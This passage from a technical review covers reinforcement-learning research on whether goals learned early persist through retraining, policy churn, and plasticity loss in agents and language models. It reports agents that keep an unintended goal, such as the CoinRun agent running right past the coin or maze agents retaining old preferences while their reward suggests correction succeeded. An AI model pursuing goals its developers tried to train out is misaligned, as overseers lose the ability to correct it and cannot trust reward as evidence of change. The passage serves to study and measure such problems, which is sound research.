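| Abbas and colleagues | Game or game mode | Idealized fresh network | Old skills forgotten; goals not tested |
| Juliani and Ash | Images or levels | Network reset each round | None possible, since the reward rule stayed the same |
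| Ahn and colleagues | Robot-arm task | Same task learned from scratch | None; success rates only |
| Platanios and colleagues, Steinparz and colleagues | Item rewards | Other agents or simple baselines | Indirect, through reward |
| Wan and colleagues | One target's reward | Mainly the best achievable return | Direct for the grid agents; reward predictions for DreamerV2 |
| Grieco and colleagues | A locked joint | Agents without a reset of σ | None possible, since the goal stayed the same |

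An agent may score low after retraining because it still seeks the red lamp, because it wanders, or because it heads for the green lamp but often fails to reach it. A high score doesn't show that the old preference is gone. Using two-stage maze training, Brown and Young found that an agent can master the new task and still follow its old preference in mazes that weren't part of retraining.

The experiments show that plasticity loss and persistent goals can occur separately. The Atari agents lost both their old skills and their ability to learn, while the grid agent, which had no neural network, kept its old target. Retraining failure is therefore poor evidence of lock-in by itself.

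A better test would reverse the reward for a trained agent, then train both its network and a fresh one on the same recorded experience, so that differences in exploration could not explain the result. Each agent would then choose between the old target and the new one, in familiar and unfamiliar mazes. If only the agent trained on the original reward went to the old target, and further training did not change its choice, that would be evidence of lock-in.

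## How goals learned first persist through later training

Brown and Young examined how their maze agents' old preferences survived a second stage of training. They also built a simple model of how this could happen in a network that learns well, where the second stage may never give the agent a reason to drop its old preference.

### The CoinRun agent

The standard example of a competent agent with the wrong goal is the CoinRun agent mentioned earlier. In this platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right end during training, so "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward. When they later placed the coin randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

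Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels largely prevented this, making agents much more likely to pursue the coin. But these agents saw randomly placed coins from the start, so the result doesn't show how many such levels it would take to correct an agent that has already learned to run right. The CoinRun tests show how an unintended goal arises, but they involved no retraining, so they don't show whether the goal would last through it.

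The agent's actor and critic also learned different goals. The critic gave high values to states at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there. Instead, the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The value network, where most research on plasticity loss has looked for damage, is therefore not enough to identify an agent's goal.

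### Training maze agents in two stages

Brown and Young trained PPO agents in one or two stages of 3 million steps each. In each stage, the agent had to reach an object of a particular color and shape in randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes. Its network had 4.8 million weights, which were random at the start of the first stage and carried over into the second.

The training goals combined three colors (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). The tests added one color and two shapes that the agents had never seen, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. The main analysis covers 108 agents, and the full dataset has 298. Some of these agents also trained with a distractor, a second object in the maze that was not the goal.

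To summarize an agent's choices, Brown and Young used the Elo system from chess, which gives each object a score V:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

If object A scores 400 points higher than object B, the agent chooses A ten times as often. Some episodes end before the agent reaches either object, so "neither" is also an option, with a score of zero. The agent tends not to pursue objects with negative scores. These scores correctly predicted about nine in ten of the agents' favorites in the test described earlier, excluding near ties, in which the agent reached the two objects at rates less than 10 percentage points apart. The score for a feature, such as red, is the average score of all objects with that feature.

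Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than color did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the color of the maze walls, had the weakest. Langosco and colleagues had found that color mattered more than shape in a different maze. Their agent had learned to reach a yellow line, and given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that this preference for the gem appeared in several training runs with different random seeds. It also suggests that visibility may have contributed to the apparent preference, because the agent saw a shrunken version of the screen in which lines disappeared about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time.

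### What survived the second stage

One agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another color. It learned to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. An agent trained only on the cross did not have these preferences as strongly.

Brown and Young compared the final score of each feature that appeared only in the first goal with its score in agents whose training was the same except that another feature had taken its place. Across all the two-stage agents without distractors, the score was much higher when the feature had been part of the first goal, whether or not the two goals shared another feature.

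Two further effects appeared when the two goals shared a feature. One agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross. The second stage strengthened its preference for red, but the agent came to value crosses far less than one that had trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young call the shared feature's gain in value strengthening and the new feature's reduced gain inhibition. Both effects appeared across the two-stage agents as a group.

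The order of training mattered when goals shared a feature. Agents often valued crosses much less if the cross belonged to the second goal instead of the first. When the goals had nothing in common, Brown and Young saw no strong order effects. They also found that agents trained on a wider variety of features later pursued more kinds of objects.

In Brown and Young's training curves, reward often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. They note that plasticity loss could also produce persistence and inhibition, but one wouldn't expect a network that can hardly learn to recover quickly. For some agents, reward didn't drop at all, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued. An agent that seeks red things will reach a red cross without retraining. A developer watching only its reward would conclude that the correction had worked immediately, when the agent had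 barely changed.

### A model of changing preferences

Brown and Young's model, called latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's millions of weights with ten numbers, w, one for each color and shape. An object has a list of features φ, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. Its value v, and the probability p that the agent pursues it when it is the only object in the maze, are

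$$v = \varphi \cdot S w, \qquad p = \frac{e^{v}}{1 + e^{v}}$$

The matrix S describes how readily the agent learns to value each feature and how training on one feature affects how much the agent values another. Brown and Young fitted a single S to all their agents.

The model then simulates training. In each stage, it adjusts w to raise the probability of reaching the goal, plus a bonus for staying somewhat random. A constant τ sets the size of the bonus. The gradient is

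$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau v)\,p(1-p)\,S^{T}\varphi$$

The first factor falls to zero when v reaches 1/τ, so training stops once the goal has this target value. Until then, w moves only in the direction Sᵀφ, which depends on the goal's features. A complete stage of training therefore changes the starting weights w₀ to

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \varphi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{T}\varphi \rVert^2}\,S^{T}\varphi$$

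The numerator is the goal's shortfall, which is its target value minus its current value. Geometrically, the update is a projection. It makes the smallest change to the weights that gives the new goal its target value.

Suppose the target value is 2, all weights start at zero, and S is the identity matrix, so features don't affect one another. Training on a red diamond divides the shortfall of 2 equally between red and diamond, so each ends up with a value of 1.

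When the goal changes to a red cross, red already contributes 1, so the shortfall is only 1. Red and cross each gain 0.5. Diamond keeps its value of 1 because it isn't a feature of the new goal.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Value of a red diamond | Value of a red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
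| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

This example reproduces all the main effects. The diamond feature persists, the red feature gets stronger, and the cross feature ends at 0.5 instead of the 1 it would have reached without earlier training. Reversing the stages gives a different result. If the first goal had been a blue diamond, which shares no features with a red cross, all four features would end at 1 in either order.

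After the second stage of the example, the red diamond is worth 2.5 and the red cross only 2. If both are in the maze, the model predicts that the agent will go to the diamond, its old goal, 59% of the time and to the cross, its new goal, 36% of the time, even though the second stage ran to completion. With the parameters that Brown and Young fitted to their agents, the same formula also gives the diamond a higher value, 1.86 compared with 1.43 for the cross. Individual agents may depart from these predictions.

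### Why the old preference survives

The mazes in the second stage contain only the red cross, so an agent that assigns value to diamonds loses no reward by doing so, and training has no error to correct. The network in this model has not lost any plasticity. It reaches the target value for every new goal, whatever it has learned before.

In the model, more training of the same kind would not help either. The gradient is zero once the red cross reaches its target value, so even another 300 million steps would leave the diamond's value at 1. In a real network, old preferences might drift or fade. Brown and Young's agents had a single second stage of fixed length, so the experiment shows that the preferences persisted but doesn't establish whether they were locked in.

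Inhibition has a related cause. As the goal's value approaches its target, the gradient shrinks for all its features, including those the agent has hardly learned. Red already supplies half the value, so cross gains only part of the rest. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, in which easily learned features dominate a network's updates and stop it from learning other informative ones. Once the network can solve its task with the first feature it learns, little error remains for learning the others.

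They also note a resemblance to the Rescorla-Wagner model of animal conditioning, which describes an effect called blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the food no longer surprises it.

A developer could try to remove the old preference by making it costly. In the model, this means putting the old goal into the second-stage mazes as a distractor. With S as the identity matrix, the weights then move in the direction

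$$(1 - p_{\text{new}})\,\varphi_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}\,\varphi_{\text{old}}$$

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the agent goes to the new and the old goal. Take the agent that has trained only on red diamonds and put both objects in the maze. At first, it goes to the red diamond 67% of the time, to the red cross 24% of the time, and to neither in the remaining 9%. Cross therefore gains value at a rate of 0.76, and diamond loses value at a rate of 0.67. Red belongs to both objects, so the two pushes nearly cancel and it gains only 0.09.

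If this training runs to completion, diamond falls from 1 to about −0.5. The agent then chooses its old goal over the new one only 8% of the time, compared with 59% after retraining without a distractor. The two retraining programs have the same intended goal and differ only in whether the agent ever meets a situation where pursuing the old goal leads it away from the reward.

The most direct test of correction in real agents would be to retrain them with distractors that penalize pursuing the old goal. Brown and Young trained some agents in two stages with distractors, but their comparisons of persistence, strengthening and inhibition use only agents trained without them. Their evidence for persistence therefore comes from retraining that never penalized the old goal.

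### History matters more than order

To test the model, Brown and Young compared it with simpler versions. One leaves out the order of the two stages, and another includes only the last stage. They measured how far each version's predicted choices were from the agents' real choices. In a harder test, they fitted the versions to agents trained in one stage and predicted the choices of agents trained in two.

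| Model | Error, all agents | Error, two-stage agents predicted from one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Ignores order | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| Considers only the last stage | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Random guessing | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

The version that uses only the last stage does much worse than the full model, which is good evidence that the first stage has a lasting effect. But the version that ignores order does almost as well, and in cross-validation the difference between it and the full model is smaller than the standard error of either. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a small part of the variation in preferences.

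These agents are therefore better described as keeping what they have learned than as favoring what they learned first. A goal learned first has an advantage mainly when a later goal shares a feature with it. However, the harder test separates the two models more clearly, so order may matter more than the overall fit suggests.

The experiment also used only one random seed per agent, though the many similar combinations of goals partly make up for this. All the agents trained with PPO and one network design, in one kind of maze, for at most two stages. The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits objects made from a color and a shape but may not suit more complicated goals. Brown and Young mention evidence from other research that much longer training can overcome a network's early reliance on easy features. If so, old preferences might matter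 less in agents that train for longer.

### When new rewards contradict old behavior

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) tested what happens when later training directly penalizes what an agent learned first. Their agents must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In a "human" environment, some situations reward only the rule-following action, while in a "sandbox" every situation rewards completing the task. An agent that moves from the first environment to the second no longer earns anything for its old behavior.

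Their theory starts with an idealized learner that counts. In a given situation, suppose it has seen the rule rewarded n_H times in the human environment and has then seen the task rewarded n times in the sandbox. With an even-handed starting assumption, its probability of breaking the rule is

$$f = \frac{1 + n}{2 + n_H + n}$$

After 100 human exposures, this probability takes 100 sandbox exposures to reach one half, and that number grows in proportion to the number of human exposures. Violations start much sooner. If an evaluator checks one decision per exposure, the first violation is more likely than not to appear within 12 sandbox exposures. After 1,000 human exposures, the probability takes 1,000 sandbox exposures to reach one half, but the first violation is more likely than not to appear within 37.

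A learner that forgets has much less protection against later training. If it moves its probability a tenth of the way toward the latest outcome after every exposure, seven sandbox exposures are enough to reverse its behavior, however long it spent in the human environment.

Brennan and colleagues then trained small neural networks in 144 situations, each described by two numbers, one for how much was at stake in the task and one for how much was at stake in the rule. In 60 of the situations, the human environment never rewarded breaking the rule. The networks encountered each situation about 139 times in the human environment, then about 21 times in the sandbox. Some networks learned to predict which action would earn the reward. Others used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that makes rewarded actions more likely. Some networks of each kind trained on their whole history,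 and the rest trained only on the newest observation.

The outcome depended mostly on replay. After the sandbox, the prediction network with full replay broke the rule with a probability of 0.12 in those 60 situations, close to the counting learner's 0.13. Without replay, the same kind of network's probability of breaking the rule passed 0.97 within 3.5 exposures per situation. The REINFORCE network almost never broke the rule with full replay and always broke it without replay. These results are averages over five seeds.

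Replay preserves old behavior here because the network is still training on the old rewards. Old data misled DreamerV2 for the same reason. At the end of the sandbox phase, about 87% of the stored observations came from the human environment. A REINFORCE network learns to take whichever action is rewarded more often, and in its stored history, following the rule still was. Limiting the buffer to the latest 2,000 observations, or about 14 per situation, made the prediction network respond to the sandbox roughly 20 times as fast as with its full history.

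This seems to conflict with the maze results, where Brown and Young's PPO agents had no replay buffer yet kept their old preferences through 3 million steps. The difference is probably in what the later training covered. The sandbox presented the same situations again and rewarded the opposite action, so each repetition trained the agent out of its old behavior. The second stage in the mazes didn't include the old goal, so nothing trained the agents out of pursuing it. If this is right, an old goal can survive even in a network that has no trouble learning, either because the agent keeps training on old rewards or because new training never involves that goal.

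The comparison is loose because Brown and Young tested preferences in new situations, while the sandbox experiment measured persistence in situations that both phases had covered. Behavior that is stable in familiar situations may not extend to others. In one test after the human phase, the REINFORCE networks always followed the rule in situations within their training range. When Brennan and colleagues doubled the task's stakes, taking them beyond the highest value in training, the same networks broke the rule 69% to 83% of the time.

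They also reversed the order, which more closely resembles correcting an agent with a bad early goal. The networks first trained on each situation about 14 times in the sandbox, then about 139 times in the human environment. With full replay, the prediction network still broke the rule about 10% of the time at the end. Without replay, its violation rate fell below 10% within about 30 observations in total, fewer than one per situation. For an agent that trains from a large buffer, discarding or relabeling the rewards recorded before the correction could therefore matter as much as the new training.

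## Policy churn and unstable values

Old goals can persist through retraining, but an agent's individual choices often change from one update to the next. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that a single update typically changes the preferred action in 6% to 9% of states. Such frequent changes could keep early behavior from becoming permanent, depending on which choices change and whether the network can still change the ones that matter.

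### How often preferred actions change

For two policies π and π′, Schaul and colleagues measured the change in state s as

$$W(\pi, \pi' \mid s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |\pi(a \mid s) - \pi'(a \mid s)|$$

W is the share of probability that an update moves from some actions to others in a given state. If an agent always takes the action with the highest value, W is 1 when that action changes and 0 when it doesn't, so the average of W is the fraction of states in which the preferred action changed. The researchers estimated this average on states from the replay buffer by comparing the current network with its target network, an older copy, when the copy was exactly one update behind.

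Across 15 Atari games, a single update changed the agent's preferred action in an average of about 9% of states for Double DQN and 6% for R2D2, a related agent that has a memory and learns from many games played in parallel. Over ten million updates, a DQN agent's preferred action changes about a million times in each state. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000, but the measured number is about one.

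Churn was usually highest early in training, but it continued after scores had stopped improving. Even when the agent was playing Pong about as well as possible, its preferred action changed in about 5% of states per update. By comparison, an image classifier learning to read handwritten digits changed its answer for each image only about ten times during all of training. In a preliminary test, an actor-critic agent had churn comparable to that of the other agents, and its churn fell to zero as the learning rate did.

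### What causes churn

Several plausible explanations for the churn failed, including that the agent switches between actions that do the same thing. Most switches were not between equivalent actions, and churn hardly changed when the researchers gave agents all 18 actions in every game, which made many actions redundant.

Churn can occur without nonstationarity, a leading suspected cause of plasticity loss. It stayed high when a copy of a trained agent continued training on data from the frozen original, which kept the data distribution fixed. It also stayed high when actual returns replaced the bootstrapped targets.

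A training method that widens the gap in value between the best action and the rest reduced churn substantially. Churn also dropped sharply when the researchers froze every layer except the last, and it rose with the number of layers they left trainable. Schaul and colleagues propose that churn requires both a deep network, in which an update can affect every state, and noisy updates. Double DQN's updates can be very noisy because each uses only 32 transitions from the replay buffer.

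### Churn as exploration

DQN agents usually explore by taking a random action with a small probability, such as 1%. When Schaul and colleagues set this probability to zero after the first 2% of training, Double DQN still did well in many games. In a second variant, they kept the random actions but had the agent act with its target network, which changed only every 120,000 frames. This removed most of the churn from its play and sometimes lowered its score. With neither random actions nor churn, performance collapsed in most games.

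Churn therefore seems to act as a form of exploration, and it may be more coherent than random actions because the same changed preferences can guide several steps in a row. Without random actions, however, R2D2 seemed to explore poorly in about half of the games. Agents also need far less churn than they have, since Double DQN kept most of the benefit when the network that chose its actions changed only about once every 1,000 updates.

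### Why scores barely move

Suppose an agent values two actions at 5.01 and 5.00. An update meant for other states raises the second value by 0.02, to 5.02. The preferred action switches and W is 1, the largest possible change. Yet if the original values were correct, the switch lowers the agent's expected return by only 0.01, or 0.2%. Even if the agent made such a switch in a tenth of the states it visits, with a discount factor of 0.99, the total loss would be about 0.1 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.1, or 2%.

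The maze agent's choice of lamp is much harder to change. If stepping west is worth 0.9 and stepping east is worth 0, an update of 0.02 doesn't change their order. The agent may alternate between two equally short paths to the red lamp thousands of times without going to the green one. Churn would then provide little of the exploration needed to correct the choice.

Schaul and colleagues saw this pattern in Catch, a small game in which a paddle must meet a falling ball. Late in training, most changes occurred while the ball was still high and the exact action didn't matter. Critical actions changed less and less often. In R2D2, as the number of updates between two policies increased, the share of states where their actions differed leveled off, usually at between 20% and 60%. The difference after 100 updates was not much larger than after 20. This suggests that many changes go back and forth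 within a subset of states, so a policy can have a high rate of churn without moving far from where it was.

### How value and policy changes reinforce each other

Some churn does affect learning. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define churn as the change in a network's output for inputs that were not in the training batch. Value churn affects value estimates, and policy churn affects the actor's choices. If a network trains on state s and action a, the value churn for another pair is approximately

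$$\Delta Q(\bar{s}, \bar{a}) \approx \alpha\,\delta\;\nabla_\theta Q(\bar{s}, \bar{a}) \cdot \nabla_\theta Q(s, a)$$

where α is the step size and δ is the TD error. Take the earlier network with features (2, 4) in the west room and (1, 2) in the east room. For the output layer, the gradients are the features, and their dot product is 10. With a step size of 0.01 and an error of 0.2 in the west room, an update raises the west room's value by 0.04. It also raises the east room's value by 0.02, although the batch contained nothing about the east room.

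In an actor-critic agent, value churn and policy churn can amplify each other. Value churn shifts the critic's estimates, which can push the actor toward the wrong actions. The actor's updates then cause policy churn in other states. The critic's next target, r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), contains errors from both networks, and training on it causes more value churn. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the chain effect.

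PPO's limit on policy changes doesn't fully prevent policy churn. Updates for other states can still push an action's probability past the limit, as happens in Moalla and colleagues' toy example.

To reduce churn, Tang and Berseth add a penalty called CHAIN. At every update, the agent draws a second batch of experience, B_ref, and is penalized for recent changes to its predictions on that batch:

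$$L_{\text{churn}} = \mathbb{E}_{B_{\text{ref}}}\big[(Q_{\text{now}} - Q_{\text{prev}})^2\big]$$

Here Q_now is the network's current prediction for a state and action in the second batch, and Q_prev is its prediction one update earlier.

CHAIN applies the penalty to the previous update as a stand-in for the next one, because the next weights don't exist yet. It applies a similar penalty to the actor.

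CHAIN reduced churn and improved Double DQN on simplified Atari games and PPO on most of the simulated robot tasks. The gains were large for big networks, where PPO's churn was also higher. With networks four times the usual width, PPO's average return on a four-legged robot task rose from 3,014 to 4,917. In two actor-critic methods that use replay buffers, reducing policy churn often helped, while reducing value churn helped only slightly. Tang and Berseth suggest that the target network already reduces value churn in these agents.

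These gains are compatible with the idea that churn helps exploration, since agents seem to need only a small part of the churn they have. But the gains don't show that the whole cycle caused the earlier, lower scores, because CHAIN also makes updates more conservative in general.

Churn can also affect important choices. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a PPO agent that learned to avoid the bottom room of a four-room grid, although the best route passes through it. The agent later forgot some of what it had learned and spent too much time in a corner whose value it had overestimated. A variant that evaluated each policy for longer before changing it had less trouble with overestimation and found the best route. The destination was the same throughout, so even this more serious instability affected only how the agent tried to reach its goal.

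### Churn and plasticity loss

In a follow-up study, *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) use the neural tangent kernel, which compares gradients across inputs, to explain how churn is linked to plasticity loss. They argue that as a network learns one task after another, its gradients for different inputs become more alike, so the kernel loses rank and each update causes more churn. That churn alters the network's predictions for later tasks before the network reaches them, which makes those tasks harder to learn.

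They found support for the first part of this account in PPO agents that played a series of levels of the shooting game Starpilot. The kernel's rank swung widely but declined overall, while the overlap between gradients rose sharply. With C-CHAIN, a version of the churn penalty designed for changing tasks, rank stayed high and overlap stayed low.

Tang and colleagues tested C-CHAIN in 24 environments with changing tasks. Sixteen were games in which the agent played five levels in turn. The average scores, summed over these games, were 55.0 for ordinary PPO, 70.8 for PPO with all its weights reset at every new level, and 101.8 with C-CHAIN. The researchers attribute the advantage over resets to the plasticity that agents also lose within a level. Another likely reason is that a reset agent has to relearn skills that an agent trained with C-CHAIN keeps, so the comparison doesn't measure plasticity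 alone.

A penalty that pulls weights back toward their initial values did better than C-CHAIN on two of four classic control tasks and in tests on handwritten digits. C-CHAIN also learned slowly at first on a task that requires a lot of exploration, perhaps because reducing churn slows the spread of exploratory behavior.

These results show that churn and plasticity loss occur together, but not that one causes the other. The penalty works largely by reducing the overlap between gradients, which also keeps the kernel's rank high, so the overlap could cause both problems. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* also attributes plasticity loss to churn and falling kernel rank together. To remedy this, it uses a layer that blends a fixed pathway with a learned one.

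### Why high churn does not make correction easy

A network whose predictions change a lot might be expected to learn quickly. Overlapping gradients explain why it may not. Suppose the maze agent values stepping west at 0.9 and stepping east at 0, and the kernel for these two estimates is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Training on one estimate moves the other 90% as far, so churn is high. The developers now move the reward to the green lamp, which reverses the correct values to 0 and 0.9. The network has to lower one estimate while raising the other, but K has an eigenvalue of only 0.1 for moving them in opposite directions, compared with 1.9 for moving them together. With a step size of 0.5 and training on both estimates, each update removes 5% of the error. The agent needs 14 updates before it prefers east, compared with two if the gradients did not overlap.

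A larger step size would not help much, because the shared direction becomes unstable at step sizes above about 1.05. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) describes the same limit for neural tangent kernels in general. An agent can therefore keep switching between similar actions and still be slow to abandon its old target.

Low churn isn't a reliable sign of health either, because it can accompany a settled policy or a failed one. In Schaul and colleagues' runs on the Atari game Freeway, two that collapsed to a score of zero had much lower churn than one that reached a high score. In Pong without random actions, churn eventually declined in an agent that played well.

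In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained language models on math problems with reinforcement learning and measured how much each update changed the models' confidence in answers to other problems. These changes grew during training. The models' average accuracy on a single attempt kept improving, but they became less likely to produce correct solutions that the original model had found. Rising churn can therefore damage some earlier abilities even while average accuracy improves.

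### Measuring whether goals drift

Changes in actions, values or returns don't show whether a goal has changed. A better test would save copies of an agent at intervals while its reward stays the same, then place every copy in the same set of mazes, each with two objects. Let P_t(A over B) be the probability that the copy from update t reaches object A rather than B. Goal drift over k updates would then be

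$$D(k) = \mathbb{E}_{(A,B)}\,\big|P_{t+k}(A \text{ over } B) - P_t(A \text{ over } B)\big|$$

If two copies prefer different actions in 10% of states but both reach the red lamp in 95 of 100 trials, the agent has churned without any sign of goal drift. If the share of trials ending at the red lamp falls steadily from 95% to 60% to 20% in later copies that still reliably reach one of the lamps, the agent's goal is drifting. Each test would need many trials, since a 50% preference measured over 100 trials has a standard error of five percentage points. The tests should also include unfamiliar mazes, because a goal can change in situations where the change wouldn't show up in the training reward.

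Differences between separately trained agents would provide a useful point of comparison. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) point out that training runs with similar returns can produce different behavior. They measure this by comparing action probabilities in the states that the trained policies visit. Comparing saved copies of one agent in the same way would reveal changes that don't show up in its returns. But it would still count a new path to the same lamp as a change, and it would miss changes in situations the agent never visits.

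Schaul and colleagues, Tang and Berseth, and Tang and colleagues did not run this kind of test in their churn experiments. Brown and Young came closer with their maze experiments, where they found coherent preferences between objects. To study persistence, however, they compared preferences at the end of training rather than from one update to the next. Their PPO agents kept old preferences through a second stage of 3 million steps, and Tang and Berseth found clear policy churn in PPO agents on robot tasks. An agent can therefore probably change its actions often while keeping the same goal, but confirming this would require measuring policy churn and goal persistence in the same agents.

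## Plasticity loss in language models trained with reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence of plasticity loss so far comes from small networks that play games, control simulated robots or classify images. Large language models differ from these networks in size, design and training, so they may not lose plasticity in the same way, or at all.

### Three stages of training

Developers usually train a language model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, which produces the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own responses, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics, the reward often comes from an automatic check of the answer.

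Each stage starts from the weights of the previous one, much like successive rounds of value learning. But reinforcement learning for language models often lacks one of the main suspected causes of plasticity loss, which is moving bootstrapped targets. GRPO, the algorithm in the studies below, has no value network and therefore no such targets. It samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one against the group's average reward.

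The usual test for plasticity loss, which compares a trained network with a freshly initialized one, is also hard to apply to language models. A network with random weights would almost never solve a math problem, so it would have almost no reward to learn from. Researchers therefore compare a heavily trained model with a less trained version of the same model, which is a looser test.

### How onset scales with model size

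Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) studied pretraining alone in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained eight GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy.

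Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model declined only after the seventh. The researchers fitted a power law to the onset:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{\,0.8269}$$

P is the number of parameters, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling a model's size multiplies T by about 1.8, so the decline starts later in larger models, but the delay grows more slowly than model size. The law predicts a decline after 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with one billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion tokens for one with seven billion.

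Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare these predictions with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), which found that one-billion-parameter models did worse after fine-tuning if they had been pretrained on more than about 2 trillion tokens. Seven-billion-parameter models showed no consistent decline at that point. The match at one billion parameters is encouraging, but the match at seven billion is weak evidence because any law that put the onset beyond 2 trillion tokens would also match, and because seven billion parameters is 22 times the size of the largest model used to fit the law.

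Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so nonstationarity can't be the whole cause of plasticity loss in these models. It may hasten the loss, since the 27-million-parameter model fell below its first Vietnamese result after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. This comparison is rough, because the first test came after 5 billion tokens in one case and 40 billion in the other.

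As in the DQN agents, no internal symptom reliably tracked plasticity loss. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer were dormant. The 12-million-parameter model had the most severe plasticity loss of the three examined most closely, but its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while its learning kept getting worse.

These results have two limitations. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared each model with its earlier self, so a model past its onset might still learn Vietnamese faster than a fresh network would. The onset may also depend on training settings. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small, made models more adaptable when used during pretraining, even when it made the base model worse. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used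 one common setting throughout.

### When fine-tuning leaves less for reinforcement learning to improve

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the transition from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on math solutions for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, then trained both versions the same way with GRPO. The scores below are averages over five math benchmarks and three benchmarks on other subjects.

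| Starting point | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes, then Rejuvenation | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

A developer who picked the version with the higher score after fine-tuning would have ended up with the worse model. The warning sign was low token entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy was 0.184 after 2 passes and 0.024 after 32. During reinforcement learning, the 32-pass model had much larger gradients, yet its weights moved less, possibly because gradients from different batches pointed in conflicting directions and largely canceled out.

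The remedy, Rejuvenation, has two steps. The first blends the fine-tuned weights with those of the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{fused}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

With α at 0.5, this halves every change that fine-tuning made. The second step finds the tokens where fine-tuning changed the model's uncertainty most and estimates how much each neuron contributed to the score of the predicted token. It then returns the top 1% of neurons for each of these tokens to their base-model values. Unlike an ordinary reset, Rejuvenation introduces no random weights, but it requires access to the base model.

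Blending accounted for most of the improvement, raising the final score from 14.9 to 17.0 without the second step. The 12.1-point gain in the table overstates the benefit, because the procedure first cuts the model's score by almost half. On math alone, the rejuvenated model scored 19.7, slightly below the 2-pass model's 20.0.

Training for 32 passes with no weight decay is also deliberately extreme. In a second experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters learned customer-service tasks that involve using tools. The final averages were 53.8 after moderate fine-tuning, 52.5 after excessive fine-tuning and 53.9 with Rejuvenation, so excessive fine-tuning had done little harm for Rejuvenation to undo.

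### How reinforcement learning narrows a model

Reinforcement learning can reduce the range of problems a language model can solve. Nguyen and colleagues, whose models showed growing churn, trained three language models on about 40,000 math problems. They measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. On the Minerva benchmark, training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a single attempt from 11.6% to 29.4%, but lowered the share of problems it solved with 256 attempts from 66.9% to 60.7%. Scores with many attempts fell in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

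Single-attempt accuracy hardly registers the loss of rare solutions. If the chance of solving a problem is p, then

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

When p drops from 1% to 0.1%, accuracy on one attempt barely changes, but Pass@256 falls from 92% to 23%.

Two mechanisms combine to produce this. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses, so a problem provides no learning signal when every response is wrong. With a 1% chance of success and eight responses per group, that happens 92% of the time. Most of the signal comes from problems the model already solves fairly often. Updates on those problems can make correct answers to other problems less likely, which Nguyen and colleagues call negative interference.

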